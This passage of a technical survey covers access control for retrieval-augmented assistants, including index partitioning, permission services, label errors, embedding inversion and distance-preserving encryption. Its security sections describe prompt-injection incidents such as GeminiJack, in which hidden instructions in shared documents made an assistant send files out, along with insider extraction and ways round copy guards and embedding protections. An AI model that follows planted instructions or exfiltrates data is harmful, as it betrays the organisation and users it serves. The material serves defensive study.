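### Separate indexes, and what they cost

With a separate index for each role, a search has nothing to filter, but a handbook that 80 roles may read needs 80 copies. Han and colleagues define three ratios for comparing designs between this extreme and a single shared index:

- **Inflation factor:** the number of vectors in an index, divided by the number of them that the role may read.
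- **Storage amplification:** the number of vectors stored, counting copies, divided by the number in the original collection.
- **Query amplification:** the average cost of a query, divided by its cost with an index made for exactly that role.

For the user who may read 2% of a shared index, the inflation factor is 50, so the search needs a candidate list 50 times as long. Han and colleagues fitted a formula for the cost of this on their own machine, for vectors of 128 numbers. With N vectors in the index and a candidate list of length e,

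cost = 0.082 log₂ N + 0.116 e + 2.31

Searching a user's own index of 20,000 vectors with a list of 100 takes about 15 units of work. Searching a shared index of a million vectors with a list of 5,000 takes about 583, so the query amplification is about 39. Nearly all of the difference comes from the longer list. Searching the million vectors with a list of 100 would take only 3% more work than searching the 20,000, but it would miss most of the permitted results.

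Separate indexes need more storage. Having one index per role multiplied storage by 5 to 15 in Han and colleagues' three test collections, and Zhong and colleagues found factors of 3.5 to 7. When users could hold up to nine roles each and every combination of roles had its own index, storage grew 408-fold.

HoneyBee, built by Zhong and colleagues, balances search speed against storage. It starts with all the documents in one partition and repeatedly splits the largest partition that serves more than one role. At each step it moves out the role whose removal should speed up searches most per extra copy stored, and it puts documents that both sides need in both partitions. It stops splitting when the storage budget runs out. The system still filters wherever a partition contains documents that some of its users aren't permitted to read.

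Zhong and colleagues tested HoneyBee in PostgreSQL on a million Wikipedia passages, with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. The speedup depended on how permissions were organised. When they followed a company hierarchy, with each office able to read its own files and those of the departments above it, HoneyBee was six times as fast as row-level security and used 1.4 times the storage, at 95% recall. With randomly assigned permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage. When the average user could read 28.5% of the collection, even a separate index for each role was hardly faster than filtering a shared one.

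VEDA, from Han and colleagues, divides the collection more finely. It first groups chunks by the exact set of roles that may read them. One group might hold chunks for personnel alone, another those for personnel and finance, and a third those for everyone. Personnel would then have to search all three groups, so VEDA combines some of them. It can copy the group shared with finance into the personnel group, which uses more storage but gives personnel an index it may read in full. It can also merge two groups, which uses no extra storage but may mix in chunks that some of the roles may not read. VEDA makes the most useful copies first, until it reaches its storage limit, and then merges. It builds an HNSW graph for groups above roughly 3,000 vectors and scans smaller ones, which is faster at that size.

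VEDA first searches the groups that the user may read in full. It then searches the mixed groups, where the user may read only some of the passages, with a short candidate list for each. It lengthens the list only if the group could still contain a closer match than the worst of the k best found so far. In the tests, it could skip the longer search on at least 68% of visits to mixed groups.

Han and colleagues compared VEDA with HoneyBee and with SIEVE, which studies past queries and builds indexes for the filters that would benefit most.

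| Collection | VEDA's speed relative to SIEVE | VEDA's speed relative to HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT-1M (1 million image vectors) | 2.2× | 13.2× |
| PAPER (2 million text vectors) | 5.6× | 42.6× |
| Amazon book reviews (212,000 text vectors) | 2.6× | 8.7× |

EffVEDA, a simplified version of VEDA, was 2.2 to 4.2 times as fast as SIEVE and 8 to 33 times as fast as HoneyBee. Planning the groups for the image vectors took two to four seconds with EffVEDA and between 77 seconds and 22 minutes with VEDA, so EffVEDA is the better choice when permissions change often.

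These speed-ups were measured on one Apple M4 Max, with synthetic permissions for 64 to 87 roles. Each query used a single role and was about something that role could read. Storage was limited to 1.1 times the size of the original collection, which is a hard test for HoneyBee because it depends on copying, and its developers reported their best results at 1.4 times or more. The figures are also averages over several candidate-list lengths rather than comparisons at equal recall.

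VEDA's advantage over SIEVE largely disappeared for users with several roles. These users can often read most of a collection, and Han and colleagues sent any query that covered more than 80% of it to a filtered global index. A filtered global index is probably enough for a company whose staff can read nearly everything. Partitions are worth considering when many users can each read only a small part of a large collection.

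### How products record who may read what

All these methods need a reliable way to tell which chunks a user may read. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, its cloud search service, describes several. The simplest is a string filter. The developer adds a field to each index entry listing the users or groups who may read it, and the application includes the caller's identity in the query. Azure only compares the two strings, so if the application sends the head of personnel's identity, Azure returns the documents that person may read, even if someone else is making the request.

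Azure can also copy permissions from where the files are stored, such as SharePoint or Microsoft's data lake storage. The application then sends the user's sign-in token with each query. Azure checks that the application may use the index, and compares the user and their groups with the access list stored for each document. A related option uses sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", and the company's policy on who may read each label. Microsoft describes these built-in options as previews. They save developers from writing filters, but the permissions are more detailed for some sources than for others. For ordinary Azure blob storage, role-based permissions apply to a whole container, so a salary review and a newsletter in the same container get the same permissions.

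A relationship-based system such as OpenFGA works out access from facts about people, folders and files. In OpenFGA's example, Anne owns the engineering folder, Beth may view it, and Carl may view only the roadmap inside it. Under the example's rule, anyone who can view a folder can view the documents in it, so Beth can read the roadmap, the architecture document and the interface design without being listed on any of them. To post-filter search results, a developer can use OpenFGA to check whether Carl may read each of 25 candidates. To pre-filter, the developer can request a list of every document Carl may read and pass it to the vector store.

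Listing every document a user may read becomes impractical when the list is long. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* recommends this method for users who can read up to about 1,000 objects, if these are a small share of the total. The hardest case is a user who may read 20,000 documents out of a million, which is too many to list and too few for post-filtering to work well. OpenFGA compares this case to searching Google Drive, and suggests that developers keep a local copy of the computed permissions and update it from a feed of changes. A final check with OpenFGA removes any document the user has lost access to since the last update. The documentation for FGA, Auth0's authorisation service, recommends a similar index of precomputed permissions for large data platforms, because calling an outside service for every row would be too slow.

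The 20,000 documents may sit in only 60 folders, and a list of 60 folders is easy to add to a search. OpenFGA suggests narrowing the search by folder and then checking the user's permission for each document returned.

### The keyword index, the reranker and the cache

In a hybrid system, the keyword search needs a permission filter too. Without one, an intern who types the merger's code name may get the draft agreement from the keyword index, which is particularly good at finding rare words. OpenFGA applies the same check to candidates from vector, keyword and hybrid search before they reach the model. That keeps the draft out of the prompt, but checking a list that has already been cut to length can leave few permitted passages in it. For good recall as well as safety, both searches need to apply the same filter before they shorten their lists.

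Many systems then use a reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each candidate and puts the candidates in a better order. The filter has to run before this step, both to keep forbidden text away from the reranker and because the reranker keeps only the best few candidates. If those are all forbidden, a later filter will leave nothing.

A cache saves time by storing the results of earlier questions. If it files them under the question alone, the head of personnel can ask what the head of sales earns, and an intern who later asks the same question will get the stored answer without any search or permission check. Arceo and Narsing warn that cached results can leak between tenants in this way. To prevent this, a system can file results under both the question and the user's permissions, or store only chunk identifiers and check them again for each user. The second method doesn't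 work for finished answers, which may combine several documents in one sentence, so a system should reuse an answer only for someone who is allowed to read all its sources.

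## When do permission filters fail?

Some failures are bugs that a developer can fix, such as a cache that skips the permission check. But a permission filter can also work as designed and still fail to prevent harm. The filter applies the stored label, so if a salary review is wrongly labelled "all staff", any employee can retrieve it. Even when the labels are correct, forbidden text can reach the prompt by a route the filter doesn't cover, and a document the user is allowed to read can contain an instruction to the model.

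### Labels that are wrong from the start

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is meant to show employees only files they already have permission to view. According to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended, because of sites open to the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot. If a manager saves a layoff plan on a site open to the whole company, the filter will correctly allow Copilot to show it to any employee who asks about next year's staffing.

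Files like this were open before the company deployed an assistant, but finding one took patience and a good guess about where to look. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that companies built their permission systems for humans and relied on the effort of searching to deter curious ones, whereas AI agents don't get tired. He also said Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells tools for monitoring agents, and Bargury gave no details, so his remark is poor evidence of how often this happens. Many companies aren't looking for the problem. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

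A few wrong labels are enough to cause a leak, because a search returns the chunks that best match the query, not a random sample. Suppose a store holds 10,000 confidential chunks and the loader mislabels ten of them (0.1%) as open to everyone. Someone browsing at random would probably never see those ten, but a user who asks about the subject of one will probably get it as the top result.

A filter that admits only chunks marked for the user's group hides an unlabelled chunk, but one that removes only chunks marked "confidential" lets an unlabelled salary review through. The first filter is safer, and its mistakes are easier to notice, because employees complain when they can't find the handbook but seldom report that they can see too much. A company can check for exposed documents before launch by signing in as an ordinary employee and asking the assistant about salaries, redundancies and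 mergers.

Correct labels don't help if the software ignores them. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, although companies had set policies to keep the assistant away from them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January and the fix to February. Microsoft blamed a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* quotes the company as saying that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". By Microsoft's account, then, the check on which emails a user may read worked, but the separate rule on what the assistant may process failed. Companies have reason to want that second rule, since an employee can easily paste a summary of a confidential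 email into a document that other people read.

### Permissions that changed after indexing

A vector store often filters on a copy of the permissions, which can go out of date. Suppose the index copies permissions from the file server every midnight, and a manager withdraws the finance department's access to a draft merger agreement at 9 a.m. For the next 15 hours, the assistant will still answer finance staff's questions about the agreement, even though they can no longer open the file. With nightly copying, the delay averages 12 hours and can reach 24.

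How soon a loss of access takes effect depends on what changed. If the index lists the groups that may read each chunk, and the application looks up the user's groups for every question, removing a person from a group takes effect at once. But removing a group from a document has no effect until the index receives the new list. An indexer that checks only for edited text may never fetch that list, because withdrawing access leaves the text unchanged.

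The final check that OpenFGA recommends catches revoked access but doesn't help with newly granted access. A new member of the merger team won't find the draft until the index is updated, because the search doesn't return it as a candidate to check. Deletion can also be incomplete. Liu and colleagues cite research in which HNSW indexes kept the embeddings of deleted documents until the indexes were rebuilt, which matters mainly if an intruder can read the store.

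### Rules guessed by a model

Keeping labels accurate is tedious, so some designs ask a language model to decide who should see what. In *ARBITER*, the best model-based filter had an F1 score of 0.89, close to a static filter's 0.93. The documents were 603 descriptions of Dungeons & Dragons spells. Each user had a character class, such as wizard or cleric, and could read only about that class's spells. A perfect filter would have blocked 261 queries and allowed 128.

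The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.87, so it let through about 23 forbidden queries and refused about 36 permitted ones. The static filter, with the same model writing the answers, had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.89, so it let through about 5 and refused about 32. The model-based filter leaked more than four times as often. The F1 scores differ by only 0.04 because F1 also depends on needless refusals, which were similar in number for both filters.

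The static filter's few leaks probably occurred because the model had learned about the game in training and could describe a spell even when the filter had withheld the document. The permission lookup, which compared the user's class with each spell's tags, probably wasn't at fault. In one example, a paladin asks about Conjure Animals, a spell outside that class, and the model answers from its training. A static filter should leak less on private documents, such as salary reviews, than it did here, because the model won't have seen them before.

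The model-based filter also benefited from background knowledge of the game. According to its instructions, wizards can use "nearly any type of magic", yet the correct response in the test is to refuse a wizard who asks about Cure Wounds, a healing spell. A model familiar with the game's rules can get this right, but it has no similar knowledge of which insurance officer may see claim 4472.

Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, show how much a model's guess can depend on obvious clues. Their filter, for engineers in the Korean car industry, checks whether a question is safe to send to an outside model, GPT-4o, or has to stay inside the company. It doesn't control who may read a document. They trained a small model on 2,340 labelled questions and tested it on new ones.

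The filter caught 100 of 101 sensitive questions (99.01%) when they named a project. Adding 90 sensitive questions without project names cut recall to 142 of 191 (74.35%), so the filter must have caught only 42 of the added 90, about 47%. One question of this type asks why a door bracket has to move and what is wrong with its current position, which reveals a weakness in the design without using any name that a filter could recognise.

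A human expert caught 76.44% of the same 191 questions and raised 11 false alarms, compared with the filter's 3. The expert disagreed with the labels often enough that some of the filter's misses are probably debatable. This disagreement is also a reason not to base access on anyone's impression of how sensitive a question sounds.

A model's guess does less damage if it can only refuse access that a stored rule allows. Its errors then deny users some answers but don't expose anything beyond what the rule permits. With error rates like those in *ARBITER*, users would lose many answers, since the filter refused more than a quarter of the permitted queries.

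### Links that lead out of the permitted set

Some RAG systems add a knowledge graph, which records the people, companies and projects mentioned in the documents and how they are connected. This helps with questions that need facts from several documents. After the vector search, the system looks up the names from the retrieved chunks in the graph and follows links to other chunks that mention them. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) calls this combination hybrid RAG, which is different from hybrid search, the combination of semantic and keyword search.

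Suppose an engineer asks what the company's login service depends on. The vector search applies the permission filter and returns an engineering document that mentions a supplier, CloudCorp. A confidential incident report belonging to another tenant also mentions CloudCorp. If the system checks permissions only during the vector search, it can go from the permitted document to CloudCorp, then to the incident report, and add that report to the prompt.

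Thornton measured how often this happens in three collections. Vector search with a tenant filter never leaked in any of them, but adding the graph without a second check produced these results:

| Collection | Groups kept apart | Queries that leaked | Forbidden items per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic company documents | 4 tenants | 334 of 350 (95.4%) | 16.0 of 110 |
| 50,000 Enron emails | 5 departments | 139 of 200 (69.5%) | 7.1 of 45 |
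| 887 sections of US company filings | 4 industries | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 0.4 of 39 |

The rates depend on how many names the groups share. Thornton also chose the boundaries, since the company filings are public and the Enron "tenants" are departments of one firm. The percentages therefore show how closely a graph can link groups that are supposed to be separate, but don't estimate how often real companies leak.

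These leaks didn't need an attacker. In the synthetic collection, ordinary queries leaked slightly more often than queries written to exploit shared names, which leaked in 94.7% of cases. The names of shared staff were a common link, but more than half of the ordinary queries that leaked did so through items nobody had intended as links, such as dates and sums of money. A company therefore can't solve the problem by removing a few well-known names from the graph.

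A second permission check, after the system follows the links and before it builds the prompt, stopped every leak in all three collections without a measurable delay. Thornton calls this per-hop authorisation, although the version tested runs this check only after following all the links. A stricter version would save work by not following links from forbidden items.

The check also removed useful material. In the synthetic collection, it cut the average context from 110 items to 56, although only 16 of the 110 were forbidden. The graph's entries for names carry no tenant label, so the check rejected them all. Thornton credits these rejections with breaking the path to forbidden chunks, but the check runs after the system has followed the links, so those chunks would fail on their own labels anyway. Thornton proposes labeling each name with all the tenants whose documents mention it, letting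 the system pass through names that the user's tenant shares, and checking every chunk it reaches. That would keep more context, but a name's entry also lists some of its relations, which may come from another tenant's files and would need their own check.

Thornton also tested the check by randomly changing the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of the graph's items. This caused no leaks, because the tenant labels were still correct and kept the tenants apart. But tenant labels don't protect a salary review in the user's own tenant, where the sensitivity label is the only barrier. If the review is mislabeled "public", the check admits it.

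In another test, the attacker put the target tenant's label on planted items, at rates of up to 10%, and again nothing leaked. A false label on the attacker's own document doesn't give access to anyone else's. But it may well make the document appear in the target tenant's search results, which could poison the answers their staff receive. Counting leaked items won't detect this. Thornton warns that the check can fail if uploaders choose their own labels, and recommends that the system assign them during ingestion.

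### Permission to read is not permission to instruct

In December 2025 the security company Noma Security reported a flaw, which it named GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's Gmail, Docs and Calendar. An attacker could hide instructions in "a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation, or an email", according to Noma's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. No employee had to open it. When an employee later searched for something on the same subject, such as the company's budgets, Gemini retrieved the attacker's document and followed the instructions. These could include sending company files to an outside address, according to Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* (2025).

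Every permission check could have returned the correct result. The employee was allowed to read both the attacker's document, which the attacker had shared, and the company files that Gemini collected. Owners normally set read permissions to keep a document from people who shouldn't see it, but here the owner is the attacker, who wants the employee's assistant to read it.

The permission test P(u, d) doesn't check whether the person who wrote document d may give orders to an assistant working with user u's access. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a program with more authority into using it on their behalf. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) examines the risk in RAG systems. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that access control has difficulty stopping instructions planted in documents with a low security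 classification. For example, any employee could post a notice containing an instruction that the assistant then follows with the chief executive's access.

Noma reported the flaw to Google in August 2025. Google worked with Noma on a fix and changed both Gemini Enterprise and the related Vertex AI Search, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma said the weakness was in the boundary between content that users control and instructions that the model follows. Stricter read permissions would have limited the damage, because the assistant could collect only what the employee could read, but they wouldn't have stopped the attack. To stop it, a company could keep documents from outside senders out of the index, give each source a trust label as well as a list of readers, or require approval before the assistant sends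 anything out.

Another flaw, SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, also exploited the victim's own access. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how a crafted link could combine prompt injection with web security flaws to steal emails and authentication codes. A single click could have been enough, according to *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026). A permission filter would not block such a request, because it comes from the victim's account and asks for the victim's own email. The security company Varonis discovered the flaw, and Microsoft patched it.

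### Extraction by people who have access

A salesperson who is about to join a competitor may be allowed to look up any customer but not to take the whole customer list. The permission test checks one user against one document at a time, so it returns the same result on the ten-thousandth request as on the first. If the salesperson may read 20,000 chunks and each answer reveals five, 4,000 questions could cover them all. A script that sends one every ten seconds would finish in about 11 hours.

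Real attacks are less efficient, because different questions often retrieve the same chunks. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) raised the number of questions from 50 to 250 and found that the leaked share of the graph's names and relationships kept rising. An attacker could speed this up by choosing questions whose answers overlap as little as possible. *LeakDojo* (2026) summarises earlier attacks in which the attacker didn't know how the system worked and could only send a limited number of questions and read the answers.

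A model that is prevented from quoting its sources can still leak the facts in them. In a test by Liu and colleagues, an attacker got past a guard against copying and recovered nearly half of the hidden facts with only three questions, adapting them to the model's answers.

Other defences reported in the same survey have similar limits. One filter blocked extraction attempts in English but leaked on 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% of those in Swahili. Another defence withheld passages whose distance from the question fell outside a safe range. This reduced copying, but a standard score for answer quality fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

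A daily limit on questions is a cruder measure, but it works against bulk copying. At 100 questions a day, the salesperson would need 40 days instead of 11 hours, which gives the company time to notice the pattern in its logs. The limit won't stop someone who wants only one customer's phone number and has permission to read it, so the company has to withdraw the permission to prevent that.

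## What if someone can read the vector store itself?

A daily limit on questions, like every permission check described so far, restricts only people who go through the assistant. An intruder who opens the vector store's files directly can read the salary reviews if the chunks are stored there as text. A more careful company might encrypt the text, keep it elsewhere, and leave only embeddings in the vector store. Each embedding is a list of, say, 1,536 numbers, but an intruder can still learn a good deal about the original text from it.

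### How an embedding becomes text again

The best-known method of embedding inversion, or recovering text from an embedding, is Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It relies on the attacker being able to check guesses by running the same embedding model. Suppose the stolen embedding represents "The head of sales earns £94,000 a year." A trained model makes a first guess from the embedding alone, perhaps "The sales team made £90,000 last year." The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding. A second trained model, the corrector, then writes a better guess. The replication study *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that the corrector uses the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding and the difference between them. The attacker repeats the cycle until the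 guesses stop getting closer.

A 2020 attack recovered 50% to 70% of a sentence's words from its embedding, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), which extends such attacks to indexes of page images. Three years later, Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly 25 words).

### What current attacks recover

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. They tested it on 800 texts of each of five kinds, each text 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

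| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general prompts | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are lower than 92%, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because the test texts were different and Elaasar and Lopes allowed the attack only five corrections, with a narrow search at each. Many of the failed reconstructions were also close to the original text. On every kind of prose, the reconstructions scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity to the original.

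The 47.4% may overstate the attack's success, though. Many health prompts follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", which a language model could partly guess, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how well the attack works without the stolen embedding. Their texts were also much shorter than a typical chunk of a few hundred words, and Kurilenko (2026), in *SHARD*, cites a replication in which Vec2Text was sensitive to text length. A thief probably won't recover a whole salary review word for word, but a name and a job title may be enough to do harm.

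Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. An attacker needs to train it only once for each embedding model and can then use it on any store built with that model.

Newer attacks need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't require training a separate inverter for each embedding model. It takes 30 seconds for an email and 90 for a web passage. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, in which an ordinary language model proposes sentences and the attacker only needs to be able to query the embedding model. Keeping the model's name secret doesn't help much. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one without any matching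 pairs of texts. The translated embeddings keep enough information to classify the underlying documents and infer some of their attributes.

A vector store therefore needs the same protection as the documents it was built from. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention rules that suit the source text, so the embedding of a confidential review is confidential, as is any backup that contains it. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), the major vendors encrypt disks and network connections, but the embeddings remain readable in memory and through the database's normal query interface. Disk encryption protects the embeddings if someone steals the drive, but an attacker with a stolen database password can still read them through ordinary queries.

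### Deleted embeddings that stay on disk

Suppose a company deletes a former employee's records from its vector store at their request. Removing an embedding from an HNSW graph would break the links that run through it, so many databases only mark it as deleted and skip it in results. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into ChromaDB, deleted 500, and confirmed that the database no longer returned them. They then read the index file directly and extracted all 500 deleted embeddings, practically unchanged.

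The index type tested in FAISS, a popular search library, has no delete function. The evidence for a third system, Weaviate, is indirect because its file format prevented extraction, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

Chakraborttii and colleagues ran Vec2Text on the deleted embeddings and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was 0.207, which is poor, but a poor reconstruction can still reveal a lot about a person. On 98 biographies of living people, the attack recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. A single correction step was nearly as good as many and took about 31 milliseconds per record, so one graphics processor could work through a million deleted records in under nine hours.

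Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents removes the deleted embeddings from the live file but not from earlier backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues instead propose epoch key rotation, which encrypts the embeddings of the person who asked for erasure and then destroys the key. This cut ROUGE-L from 0.207 to 0.000. It took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, compared with 2.25 seconds for a rebuild, and produced a signed record of the deletion for auditors.

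Their comparison is unfair to rebuilding, however. They give the rebuild a score of 0.207 because an attacker may have copied the index beforehand. But they acknowledge that embeddings copied before a key rotation can also be inverted, so key rotation would score 0.207 too on the same assumption. To make old backups unreadable as well, a company would have to encrypt embeddings before they first reach the disk and keep the keys out of the backups. It would also have to make sure the key can't be recovered after deletion. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that an ordinary delete in SQLite, a common small database, can leave the key recoverable from the file. The encrypted points also stay in the graph and interfere with searches. In the test, recall over the top ten results fell to 90.4%.

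### When a low score means a weak attacker

The same experiments show that a reconstruction score can easily mislead. On real intensive-care notes with no defence in place, Vec2Text scored only 0.009. The notes were as exposed as the Wikipedia texts, but the attack's corrector had little training on doctors' shorthand. Further training on medical text raised the score to 0.077, and a wider search raised it to 0.232 on the records the researchers kept for that test. A useless defence would have seemed to work if someone had tested it against the first version of the attack. In their survey, Liu and colleagues use this case to argue that a near-zero score is evidence that a defence works only if the attack succeeds on the unprotected system.

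A low average similarity score can also hide serious leaks. When Chakraborttii and colleagues added so much noise to the Wikipedia embeddings that almost nothing of the originals remained, ROUGE-L was still about 0.073, because any two passages of fluent English share some words. On 1,000 invented clinical records, the attack averaged 0.085, barely above that level, yet it recovered the patient's surname in 49.9% of them. It recovered no dates of birth or medical record numbers. A company that wants to know what a thief could learn should count the names, diagnoses and sums of money recovered, and not rely on overall similarity.

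### Encryption that preserves distances

Ordinary encryption turns an embedding into apparent noise, which protects it but makes it useless for search. Distance-preserving encryption tries to keep just enough structure for a cloud provider to rank chunks without being able to read them. The version that Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* multiplies every embedding by a secret number s and adds a little random noise:

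- stored chunk: e′ = s·e + noise of length less than 3sβ/8
- question: q′ = s·q + noise of length less than sβ/8

Here β is a margin that the company chooses. The two noise vectors combined are shorter than sβ/2, so each encrypted distance differs from s times the true distance by less than sβ/2. Suppose the handbook's chunk on parental leave is closer to the question than its chunk on sick pay by more than β. Scaling makes that gap more than sβ. The noise can change each distance by less than sβ/2, so the chunk on parental leave still ranks first. Chunks whose distances differ by less than β may change places.

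With s = 3 and β = 0.2, the encryption cut Vec2Text's BLEU score from 83.0 to 12.4. BLEU scores text from 0 to 100 based on matching runs of words. The encryption processed 2,339 embeddings a second, compared with 250 to 300 for an earlier system that used partially homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers.

The drop in BLEU overstates the protection. ROUGE fell only from 0.95 to 0.49, so about half the wording still matched. The secret number adds little protection because, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out about an earlier scheme, an attacker can undo any such scaling by resetting every embedding to length 1. That leaves only the noise, which is shorter than 3β/8, or 0.075, for embeddings of length 1. The rescaled embedding then has a cosine similarity of more than 0.997 with the original.

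Small changes like this can still disrupt Vec2Text. Morris and colleagues found in 2023 that slight noise cut its BLEU score to 13% of the usual level and reduced search performance by only about 2%. But they warned that an attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might do better. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) develops an attack of this kind, which learns to clean the embeddings and then invert them. Ye and colleagues tested only the standard Vec2Text, so their result of 12.4 could also reflect a weak attacker.

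### Permissions built into the embeddings

A related idea uses secret transformations to enforce permissions as well as hide content. Each access policy, such as "finance staff" or "merger team", gets its own secret transformation for embeddings. A trusted server holds the secrets and transforms each chunk's embedding before sending it to the vector database. When a finance employee asks a question, the server transforms the question's embedding with the finance secret. The result is close to relevant finance chunks and far from chunks under other policies, so the database needs no metadata filter.

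In *Trans-RAG*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for organisations that want to share a search without trusting one another. In each of three rounds, it shuffles the numbers in each embedding, adds a little noise that depends on the secret key, slightly compresses large values, and rotates the result. All of an organisation's embeddings get the same rotation, so the distances between them barely change. Embeddings from organisations with different rotations end up almost at right angles. The average angle between them rose from 58.33° to 89.90°, and 99.81% of cross-organisation pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.1.

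Search quality fell by 3.5%, and the transformation added about 70 to 110 milliseconds per query for embeddings of 768 or 1,024 numbers. With partially homomorphic encryption, one query over 10,000 documents took about ten hours.

Random rotations make cross-policy matches unlikely but don't rule them out. Another design guarantees the separation with an anchor, a few extra numbers shared by every chunk under a policy. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, work out how strong the anchor has to be. Each policy's anchor has length 1 and is at right angles to every other policy's anchor. The server multiplies the anchor by a strength M and attaches it to the rotated embedding, which also has length 1. The combined vector has length √(1 + M²), so every cosine similarity has the denominator 1 + M².

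If the question and the chunk fall under the same policy, the rotation leaves their original cosine similarity, cos, unchanged, and the matching anchors add M². If they fall under different policies, the anchors contribute nothing, and the rest can't exceed 1:

- same policy: (cos + M²) / (1 + M²)
- different policies: at most 1 / (1 + M²)

A permitted chunk's numerator is lowest when cos = −1, where it equals M² − 1. If M² > 2, this is greater than 1, the highest numerator a forbidden chunk can have, so every permitted chunk ranks above every forbidden one, whatever they are about. With M = 1.5, permitted chunks score at least 0.38 and forbidden ones at most 0.31.

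The guarantee covers only the order of the results, so if a user may read three chunks and the system fetches five, the other two will be forbidden unless the system also rejects scores below a cutoff between 0.31 and 0.38. M can also be too large. One published implementation sets it to a billion, which works with the distance measure it was written for. With cosine similarity, though, dividing by 1 + M² makes the differences between permitted chunks too small for the computer to represent, and Nouyep and colleagues measured recall of 0.02.

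### What a few hundred known texts give away

Nouyep and colleagues tested Trans-RAG, the anchor design, a commercial kit for distance-preserving encryption, and a combination of the first two. They used three embedding models, which produce vectors of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers. On 3,600 medical documents under nine policies, an unprotected search returned at least one forbidden chunk for every query, and about 86% of the chunks it returned were forbidden. With any of the four protections, the search returned no forbidden chunks, and recall matched that of a search over permitted documents alone.

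They then gave an attacker some aligned pairs, each an original embedding and its transformed version. A rotation is a fixed set of multiplications and additions, so an attacker with enough pairs can treat them as equations and solve for the rotation. Nouyep and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least 80% of its top ten search results were among the correct results. The ranges cover the three embedding models.

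| Protection | Pairs needed to recover original embeddings | Pairs needed to forge a query |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| Anchor | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| Distance-preserving encryption | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |
| Trans-RAG with anchor | 200–400 | 500–1,800 |

Longer embeddings made recovery only slightly harder because they contain much redundancy: in all three models, fewer than 300 directions account for 90% of the variation. Forging a query is harder than recovery, since the attacker has to imitate the secret transformation well enough to find real chunks under the target policy. For most designs, forgery also became harder as embeddings got longer. The anchor design is the exception because it uses one rotation for all policies. An employee can learn that rotation from pairs under their own policy, and then needs only one pair from the target policy to find its anchor.

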